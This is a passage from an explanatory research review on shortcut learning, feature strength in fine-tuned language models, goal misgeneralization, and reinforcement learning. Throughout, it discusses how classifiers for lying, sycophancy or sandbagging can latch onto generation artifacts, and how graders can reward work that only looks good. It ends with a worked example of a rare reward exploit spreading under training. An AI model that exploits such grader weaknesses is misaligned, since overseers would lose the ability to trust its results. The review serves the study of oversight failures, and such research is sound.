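Wurgaft and colleagues' formula lets the model's predictions shift gradually from one strategy to the other. In it, the evidence for the better predictor grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the evidence grows with the square root of that number, for instance, doubling the complexity penalty quadruples the number of examples needed to reach the crossover. They fitted three constants on some of the training conditions, and the formula then closely matched the Transformers' predictions in the others too.

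Wider networks tended more towards memorising, which suggests that larger models may need less data before they abandon a simple rule. But in experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so it isn't clear that larger models would also switch sooner to predicting a grader's mistakes.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a parallel in Bayesian statistics, where solutions with lower loss and higher complexity replace simpler ones with higher loss at critical points as the number of examples grows. But networks train by gradient descent, and whether this Bayesian theory also predicts the solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

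Ordinary training does not always find the shortest description. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Standard training moved networks away from perfect solutions they already had. Training to minimise description length favoured the perfect solutions over approximate ones.

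The estimate of a rule's description length is also uncertain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the method useful but crude. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) gives it a firmer basis by proving that, on average, the extra code length during learning is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the range of weights that the same procedure could produce from those inputs.

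Their proof assumes that a network fits its training labels well without strongly memorising them, which they could not check directly. Even where this holds, the proof gives only an upper bound on the extra penalty for each cue. If the bound overstates the penalties for two cues by different amounts, the predicted crossover will be wrong.

How hard a rule is to learn depends on the learner, so pretraining could change it greatly. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has some of the information that a complex rule requires, so it could learn the rule from less additional data. Donoway and colleagues add that if a model already has a small set of candidate rules, one or a few examples may be enough to select one. That could make the intended feature much easier to learn, but for a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, it could also make it easier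 to learn what a human grader will believe.

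## Which cues a pretrained language model prefers

A network that starts from random weights has to learn every cue from its training data, but a pretrained language model can already recognise many cues, such as the language of a text, its tone and, to some extent, whether it is true. Fine-tuning may only have to connect one of these cues to the label or reward, so a cue's availability depends heavily on what the model learned during pretraining.

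### Representing a cue and preferring it

A model that can use one cue may still rely on another. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, studied this in RoBERTa, an early language model. They pretrained 12 versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published version, which had trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each version to classify sentences on data where a grammatical cue and a surface cue predicted the label equally well. In one task, in every positive sentence, the main verb ended in "-ing" and "the" came before "a".

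Versions with little pretraining could learn the grammatical cues when no other cue predicted the label, but they strongly preferred a surface cue when one also predicted it. The published version favoured the grammatical cues fairly regularly. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models learn to represent grammatical features early, and that most of pretraining goes into learning which features matter.

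How easily a model's knowledge can be read from its activations may matter more than whether the model has that knowledge. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is on. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned models on the animals for some places, presented as emblems in an invented novel, without mentioning continents. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could get Munich right only by using its knowledge of where the two cities are.

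Before fine-tuning, the researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the original answers for 70 relations in 11 models. Within each model, the probe's accuracy on a relation correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

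This agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that image networks favoured the cue that was easiest to decode before training. But Mehri and Schütze used tasks with no competing cue, so they measured how available a relation was, not whether a model would prefer it to another cue. They also didn't change how readable a relation was, so something else could explain part of the correlation, although it remained strong after they controlled for four likely alternative explanations.

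A network's starting weights may also affect which cues it prefers. Anguita (2026) analysed a simplified type of network mathematically in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* and found that smaller starting weights in the earlier layers allowed fine-tuning to both reuse and refine pretrained features.

### A strength score for each feature

The 2026 feature-strength study, which the earlier example of Spanish code and English prose came from, tested many pairs of cues against each other. A human researcher designed the experiments, and AI systems did most of the work. These systems included an automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

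The study used 37 features of text, each with two possible values.

| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4 | Contains code or not; full of exact figures or not |
| Style and voice | 11 | Spanish or English; confident or hedged |
| Structure | 6 | Questions or statements; argues a position or describes neutrally |
| Content and behaviour | 7 | False or accurate; harmful or harmless advice |
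| Inserted marks | 9 | A random string; a particular emoji; all capitals |

The 37 features form 666 pairs, and for 663 of them it was possible to write passages with all four combinations of values. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended values. Both categories covered the same topics, so a classifier could not use the topic to tell them apart.

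Each classifier sorted passages into two categories, X and Y. The one trained on Spanish code and English prose sorted by language when the two cues conflicted. The researcher also trained a classifier with the pairing reversed, with English code in one category and Spanish prose in the other. With two versions of each pair, there were 1,326 contests.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters. One method fine-tuned the whole model until it answered X or Y correctly. The other left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations. Some probes used activations averaged over the whole passage, and others used only those at the last position in the prompt, just before the model answered.

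The result of each contest was a margin in log-odds, the same scale as an ideal learner's weights. For example, if a classifier follows language with 99% confidence on Spanish prose and 90% confidence on English code, its log-odds are 4.60 and 2.20. The margin is their average, 3.40 in favour of language.

The researcher then looked for a single strength, *s*, for each feature, such that the margin between features A and B was approximately

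*s*(A) − *s*(B).

Suppose language has a strength of 9, code 5 and lying 1. Language should then beat code by 4 and lying by 8, and code should beat lying by 4. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every strength would not change these predictions. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how a game between them will go, even if they have never met.

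To test the idea, the researcher left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the others, and predicted the missing result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When cue A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time in fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Differences in the passages' length, topic and layout predicted the winner little or no better than chance.

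A small set of numbers can therefore summarise hundreds of contests. But the test only covers new pairings of features that have already competed in other contests, so a developer who wanted to know the fine-tuning strength of a new feature would still have to run some contests with it.

### Strong and weak features

The strongest features included language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout a passage. Among the weakest were lying, harmfulness, references to being an AI, and sycophancy, which here meant going along with a user's false claim.

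These weak features are often the ones developers want a safety classifier to detect. Suppose a developer wants to catch models that deliberately underperform but has no natural examples, so they generate some with a special procedure. A classifier trained on these examples may learn to recognise signs of the procedure and miss real cases. The ranking suggests this is a serious risk whenever the procedure changes the text in a consistent way.

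Making the lies more blatant did little to make the classifier sort by lying. One test of lying against emotional tone included a calm passage, false in every sentence, claiming that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. The classifier still sorted it by its calm tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. Across the features whose intensity could vary, strengthening the losing feature moved the fine-tuning margin towards it by 3.7 on average. This reversed 58% of the near-ties but not the contests with wide margins. The probes' margins moved by only 0.22, and one of their 663 contests changed winner.

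The two methods also ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it shifted the model's average activations, much as a cue's scale determines how fast a linear model learns it. Fine-tuning was more sensitive to inserted marks than those averages would suggest. A string that appears once should have little effect on the average over a long passage, but fine-tuning can teach a model to detect it. An oversight artifact, such as a stock phrase that graders happen to like, could be just as brief.

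The size of a feature's effect on activations predicted its strength in fine-tuning better when measured at the position where the model was about to answer (rank correlation 0.85) than when averaged over the passage (0.63). Language was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle layers, where argumentative structure was among the strongest features. Lying and sycophancy were weak in every layer.

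The researcher repeated the contests for the safety features with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. All of these features became stronger in fine-tuning. Harmfulness improved a lot, but the others improved less, so most stayed near the bottom of the ranking.

Other evidence on scale is mixed. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three learned accidental patterns in the data, such as leaving out an introductory line like "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

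A preference for a superficial cue can grow with model size. *Formality is Favored* (2024) fine-tuned models on conflicting claims, some written like newspaper articles and others like social media posts. The models tended to adopt the newspaper version, and in the Pythia family this preference increased with size. Newspaper style may be a useful sign of accuracy in ordinary text, but anyone can imitate it.

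### How far the ranking holds

The ranking of features was similar across models. When the researcher repeated the contests on four other models from three families, the rank correlations with the original ranking were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. Putting the question in a chat format left the winner unchanged in 91 of 100 pairs.

Other checks used different kinds of training. In one, a reward model learned from preference data in which better answers also differed in style. The model tended to pick up the style feature that had won the classifier contests. In another, the researcher trained models to behave differently in the two categories, for example cheerfully in one and gloomily in the other. When one feature was clearly stronger, the behaviour followed it in about 90% of conflict cases. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better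 and worse responses without a separate reward model, gave almost the same result.

Refusing requests also followed the stronger feature about 90% of the time, and expressing caution and disclosing information each did so about 80% of the time. These results suggest that the preferences come partly from the pretrained model, not just from one way of training a classifier. But the study did not test reinforcement learning, which the researcher lists as future work.

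The ranking had several exceptions, in which reversing the correlation between two features changed which one won. This should not happen if each feature has a single strength. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. The winner also changed for sycophancy and hedging, and for sycophancy and parenthetical asides. These changes happened almost only in fine-tuning, usually when the two features had related effects on the model's activations. But many pairs of related features did not behave this way, and the researcher could not find out why.

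When two features were similar in strength, fine-tuning gave unstable results. In about 40% of these runs, the classifier used neither feature and gave the same answer to almost every passage. Repeating a run on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier used. D'Amour and colleagues associate this kind of variation between models trained the same way with underspecification.

The ranking was also less reliable when six features competed at once. Fine-tuning and probe results agreed less, and how much they disagreed depended on the layer probed. Real training data usually contain many cues, so this exception could matter more than the few reversals.

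The researcher rates the work as slightly less rigorous than an interim update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Because AI systems wrote so much of the code, the researcher thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The main worry is the generated passages, which the researcher only spot-checked. The write-up is also inconsistent about whether the comparison between models covered all 37 features or an earlier set of 21. The checks on reward models and preference training used only the 21.

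The comparisons so far involve pairs of cues that always agree in training. The researcher also found that examples in which the two cues disagree, or a prompt that named the intended cue, could often shift fine-tuning towards the weaker cue.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also infer a rule from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This in-context learning shows a model's preferences before any fine-tuning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two cues agreed. In one case, all the positive examples were favourable film reviews and all the negative ones unfavourable restaurant reviews. The researchers then asked the models about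 cases where the cues conflicted, such as a favourable restaurant review.

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to a review's topic, length or final punctuation mark. Measured by description length, a punctuation mark is a much simpler cue than sentiment, so pretraining had made the more complex cue easier to use. On comments labelled for toxicity, however, neither model had a clear preference.

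The models differed when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often each model followed a competing cue when the cue conflicted with the correct judgement.

| Competing cue | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Overlap in wording | 69.5% | 39.2% |
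| Length | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The base model usually followed the type of text, while the instruction-trained model favoured the correct judgement in every row. Instruction training may have included similar tasks. The two models also had different pretraining data, so instruction training may not account for the whole difference.

Strong preferences were hard to override. Si and colleagues replaced half the examples with ones where the two cues disagreed and the label followed the competing cue, so that cue matched all 16 labels and the standard cue matched only eight. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-trained model's use of the competing cue rose from 30.5% to 51.6%. An ideal learner with no prior preference would have followed it almost every time. Using meaningful words as labels, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1, had a slightly larger effect.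 The researchers could not explain how the preferences arose from pretraining.

*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, which accept both images and text. In one task, a model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", then had to name a yellow cube.

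On average, the models preferred shape to colour, whereas the image networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained from scratch preferred colour. The preference for shape was usually stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. In the descriptions, the models gave more weight to whichever property came first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat word order as a hint, since people often mention the most useful property first. But the size and even the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks.

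The preferences a model shows when it learns from examples in a prompt do not always predict its preferences after fine-tuning. In the feature-strength study, the two had a rank correlation of about 0.63 over 32 pairs, but the small model could barely do the task in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in-context learning and fine-tuning had similar biases on artificial languages, and that these biases became less similar as the models saw more examples and learned the languages better.

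A model's preferences can also change suddenly during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints (saved versions) of the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus. In one test, the prompt contained simple sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next sum broke the sequence, so a model could either do the arithmetic or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 answered correctly 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At 2.19 trillion tokens it scored 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it scored 81.7%.

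Another of their tests resembles the choice between an answer that is correct and one that looks correct to a grader. The prompt gave examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, so a model could learn to label claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The test claims included surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and common misconceptions. The checkpoints again switched between the two rules and did not steadily improve with further pretraining.

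Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so it would not have revealed the switches. Larger models followed the intended rule more often, but they still switched on harder tasks. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not eliminate it. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple mechanisms compete with general ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which prevail. In a small experiment, they chose pretraining data that favoured one rule or the other, and the model's behaviour stabilised in the chosen direction.

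This instability is compatible with the similar rankings across models in the feature-strength study. That study compared finished models and ranked many features at once, while Wen and colleagues followed individual contests through pretraining. The overall ranking could stay much the same even if a few close contests changed winner.

The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of later training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly safer. Wen and colleagues then used their tests to pick one checkpoint that tended to follow the intended rules and another that did not. After giving both the same general fine-tuning, they measured how well each resisted attacks that begin the model's reply with the start of a harmful answer. The first checkpoint scored 53% and the second 21%, although the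 second had trained on 0.4 trillion more tokens.

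## How many separating examples change the outcome

A model may stop following its preferred cue if enough training examples separate that cue from the intended one. But even a fairly large share of such examples can be too small. BERT, an early language model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 10% of the training pairs that shared their words, the second sentence did not follow from the first. BERT still treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge". Researchers could tell with over 90% accuracy from BERT's activations who had done what to whom, so the model had the relevant information.

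### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities explain such cases: extractability and evidence. Extractability is how easily a model can detect a feature after pretraining, which makes it a form of availability. They measured it in bits, by prequential coding. Relative extractability is the bits for the shortcut divided by the bits for the intended feature, so a value below 1 means the shortcut is easier to detect. Evidence is the share of training examples that contain the shortcut without the intended feature, and so have the negative label.

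In the first experiment, a small recurrent network was trained from scratch on 200,000 lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether a list contained the number 2. When the intended feature was whether the list contained a 1, which is equally easy to learn, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the lists (about 200) were separating examples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with a large share of separating examples.

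The researchers then fine-tuned language models on 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the intended feature was the correct use of words like "ever", and the shortcut was the presence of a negative word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the shortcut, so it separates the two. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of separating sentences needed for a nearly perfect score.

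The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer separating examples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn it without any separating examples. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature's extractability changed the share of separating examples required, so they don't claim a causal link.

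### The same test with reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test with a policy. Each prompt began with the two cues, followed by the opening words of a film review, which GPT-2 had to continue. It earned a high reward for positive text when the intended feature was present and for negative text when it was absent. A second model scored how positive the text was.

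For each of three tasks in which the shortcut was easier, the table shows the share of separating prompts needed for a high reward on prompts containing only the shortcut.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
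| An even number of spaces in the opening words | Prompt starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

These shares come to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 of the 24,576 training prompts. In three other tasks, the intended feature was the easier one, and the policy earned a high reward on shortcut-only prompts whatever their share in training.

The 50% result is probably not a success. When half the prompts contain only the shortcut, a quarter contain both features and a quarter contain neither. A policy that always writes negative text is then correct on 75% of prompts, including every shortcut-only one. In this task, the reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. So there is little reason to think that it learned to count spaces.

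The policies also had trouble with prompts that contained only the intended feature, a kind of prompt that never appeared in training. More separating examples helped with these prompts in the rating task, but generally not in the other tasks. Lovering and colleagues had seen similar failures in their small networks. One explanation is that the training data are also consistent with a third rule, which gives a positive answer only if both cues are present.

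| Case | Correct answer | Shortcut rule | Intended rule | Rule that requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither cue | No | No | No | No |
| Shortcut only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Intended feature only, absent from training | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Shortcut-only examples can rule out a rule that relies on the shortcut alone, but no number of them can rule out one that requires both cues. For instance, a reward model trained on wrong answers that look right might learn to reject them and still reject correct answers that look wrong.

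Reinforcement learning may need more separating examples than supervised training. In Cruz and colleagues' toy task with two equally extractable cues, a small Transformer trained by reinforcement learning earned over 90% of the maximum reward with 10% separating examples, while 0.1% was enough for Lovering and colleagues' classifier. But the networks and tasks also differed, so the training method may not explain the gap. Cruz and colleagues' results also leave out runs in which the policy did badly on prompts with neither cue. A larger version of GPT-2 and a task about toxic text gave similar results.

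### Number or share

Both groups kept the size of the training set roughly fixed, so the number of separating examples and their share rose together. The feature-strength study varied the two separately. The researcher added counterexamples from both mixed cells, such as Spanish prose and English code, and labelled them by the weaker feature. In both fine-tuning and probing, the outcome depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data.

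Description length leads to a similar answer, since in the crossover formula of Marty and colleagues, the extra bits a shortcut needs come from its exceptions. Correcting 100 exceptions takes about 470 bits in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 810 in one of 10,000, so spreading the same number of exceptions over ten times as many examples somewhat increases the bits needed. With 1,000 exceptions among the 10,000 examples, correcting them takes about 4,700 bits.

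In another experiment, the researcher added one whole mixed cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other mixed cell. Suppose a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose should learn to detect code. Adding English code shows that code doesn't have to be in Spanish. But the classifier could still learn to accept anything that is code or Spanish, and only testing it on Spanish prose would reveal the mistake.

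The third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats. A nat is a unit of log-odds, and each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The classifier handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1.

Most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. The third cell also had almost no effect when the shortcut was leetspeak. If a developer's lie detector has learned to recognise how the false passages were produced, adding true passages produced in the same way supplies only one of the two mixed cells. The developer may also need lies from another source, which are often the hardest examples to get.

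### Goal misgeneralization in games

Researchers can set the exact share of separating examples in video games because a program generates the levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used such games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from cases where an agent can no longer act sensibly.

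In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right end. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Some agents reach a coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

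Agents trained with the coin placed at random in only 2% of levels were much less likely to skip it than agents trained with no such levels, and raising the share reduced skipping further. Even the agents trained with no such levels missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin had some influence on them.

Separating examples were less effective in a maze game. A mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Many of these levels separated the cheese from the corner by only a short distance, so going to the corner first was probably only a small detour. The distance between the cues can therefore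 matter, as well as the number of examples that separate them.

There may also be more than two cues. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both describe what the CoinRun agent did in ordinary levels. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different cue than the agent had from the same levels.

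### Colour against shape

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why.

The researchers noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time, so they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the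 gem.

This happens because the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, but it can see a yellow gem.

The researchers tested this with 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel. Some agents did not fit this explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red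 line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

Trainers who misidentify the cue an agent uses may add examples that don't separate it from the intended one. They might, for instance, add levels with red lines to teach shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would also reach those lines and earn full reward without learning anything about shape. A level with a red gem as a decoy would be more useful.

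In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing only a few of these agents would probably have missed it.

### Searching for rare separating levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that follows a proxy when separating levels are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a share *α* of levels separates the true goal from a proxy, such as going to the corner. Following the proxy lowers the average return by at most *α*, so a policy trained to within *ε* of the best possible average can still follow the proxy if *α* is no greater than *ε*. For example, if 1% of levels are separating, a policy trained to within 0.02 of the best average return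 may still follow the proxy.

They compared this with training that minimises the policy's worst regret on any level. Regret is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the current policy's return. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, however rare such levels are. An adversary that looks for high-regret levels would therefore choose these, and the policy would have to learn from them. In their idealised setting, the best policy has no regret on any level, so a policy whose worst regret is within *ε* of the minimum has regret of at most *ε* on every level.

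Their experiments used three games. In ordinary training, a program generated new levels at random, with a fixed share of separating ones.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

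Two of these shares are well above the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun, so 2% is not a general rule. Training for much longer in Cheese on a Dish made the policy only slightly more robust, even though it would have trained on many more separating levels. This was a test of one game, but it suggests that the share of separating levels may matter more in reinforcement learning than in the feature-strength classifiers. One possible reason is that a classifier trains on the same exceptions repeatedly until it fits them, while these policies trained on a constant supply of new levels.

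The regret-based methods worked with fewer separating levels. One method stores the levels with the highest regret so far and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced one also randomly edits these levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version learned the true goal when 1% of levels were separating levels. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, the editing method remained robust in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

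Exact regret can rarely be computed, because that requires knowing the best possible return on each level. The practical estimate uses the highest return the policy has achieved on that level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The separating levels there have many keys and few chests, and a policy seldom does well on them by chance, so using its best return so far underestimates its regret.

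With no separating levels in the original supply, the approach could succeed only if the edits could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on those levels, which is a serious limitation for oversight artifacts. If a grader gives full marks to bad work that looks good, the policy has no measured regret on the cases where it goes wrong.

### When a network memorises the exceptions

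A classifier can also memorise the separating examples instead of learning the intended feature, as Shah and colleagues found. The clearest evidence comes from Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land and water birds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of each type of bird appears on its matching background in training, while the test pictures are evenly divided. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the number of training pictures in each group.

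| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Land birds** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Water birds** | 56 | 1,057 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures separate the bird from the background, and just 56 of those show water birds.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models make better use of such exceptions. They weighted the examples so that each group counted equally, so one water bird on land counted as much as about 62 land birds on land. They trained classifiers of different sizes on features from a pretrained image network, and networks of different widths to recognise hair colour in the celebrity photographs.

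| | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds, models large enough to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| Hair colour, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Hair colour, networks large enough to fit all the data | 0% | Over 60% |

The larger models had lower average error, so they would have scored better on an ordinary test. They also classified every exception correctly in training, but they had memorised the exceptions and still relied on the background for new pictures. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports the same pattern without any weighting, with perfect training accuracy in every group but failure on new pictures of water birds on land.

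Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models favour whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise. Suppose a model recognises backgrounds perfectly but misreads 10% of the birds. It would have to memorise the 240 exceptions if it classified by background, or about 480 misread pictures if it classified by bird. Classifying by background therefore takes less memorising, even though the bird is the intended feature.

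They proved a version of this for a linear classifier with extra random inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training favours the one with the smallest weights, and memorising an example makes the weights larger. If at most about one example in 2,000 is an exception and the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended feature, a large enough classifier is wrong on at least two-thirds of the group it does worst on. In one such case, a classifier without the extra inputs is wrong on less than a quarter of its worst group. Counting the exceptions more heavily in training doesn't help the large classifier, because once it can fit every example, this no longer affects which solution it reaches.

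Discarding data helped. The researchers randomly removed pictures until all four groups were the same size as the smallest, which left about 5% of the bird pictures. Large models trained on the remaining pictures did about as well as, or better than, the best small models trained on all of them. On hair colour, worst-group error fell to 15.1% with 3.4% of the photographs. Average error was 11.1%, almost the same as the smallest network's 11.3%.

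This seems to contradict the finding that the number of separating examples matters, not their share. Removing pictures cut the separating examples from 240 to 112 but raised their share from 5% to 50%, and the large models improved. Both results can be true if the outcome depends on how well a model can read the intended feature. In the example above, a model trained on the 224 remaining pictures would have to memorise 112 exceptions to use the background, but only about 22 misread birds to use the bird. If the model never misread a bird, extra pictures of matching birds and backgrounds would add nothing to memorise under either rule, so only the number of exceptions would matter. The feature-strength study used passages that a second model had checked for both features, so its classifiers may have been closer to this case.

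Later methods use the exceptions without discarding as much data. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) compares several methods on the bird pictures. The first column of results gives average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 70.7% |
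| Removing pictures to balance the groups | 92.0% | 88.1% |
| Focusing on the group with the highest loss | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Giving more weight to pictures an earlier model got wrong | 93.1% | 86.2% |

Focusing on the worst group did slightly better than balancing, though Sagawa and colleagues note that this method needs strong regularisation, such as a large penalty on the size of the weights, to stop a network from memorising. The method in the last row, from *Just Train Twice*, doesn't require trainers to know which training pictures are exceptions, which is useful when they don't know what the shortcut is.

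All three alternatives lowered average accuracy by at least five percentage points. Some loss is expected because the background helps classify pictures like those in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a shortcut can improve predictions on data from the training distribution.

The exceptions also need to be varied. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods on bird pictures in which the exceptions had a different mix of species than in training. Most existing methods became noticeably less accurate on the worst group, although the birds and backgrounds still conflicted in the same way. With only 56 training pictures of water birds on land, a network may learn to classify the species in those pictures correctly without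 learning to ignore the background for other species.

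## What reinforcement learning selects for

A classifier learns from every separating example because each one comes with the correct label, whatever the classifier predicted. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward for the attempt the policy made. If the policy never tries a strategy, training can't reinforce it, even if it would have received a high reward. So whether a policy ends up following the intended feature or an oversight artifact depends partly on how often it already follows each one.

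### How a rare strategy takes over

Suppose a policy does honest work on 99% of its attempts at a task, and 20% of these honest attempts earn the reward. On the other 1%, it uses an exploit, a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and always succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, 198 of the 990 honest ones and all 10 exploits earn the reward. If training makes the policy copy its rewarded attempts, the exploit's share rises from 1% to 4.8% (10 of 208).

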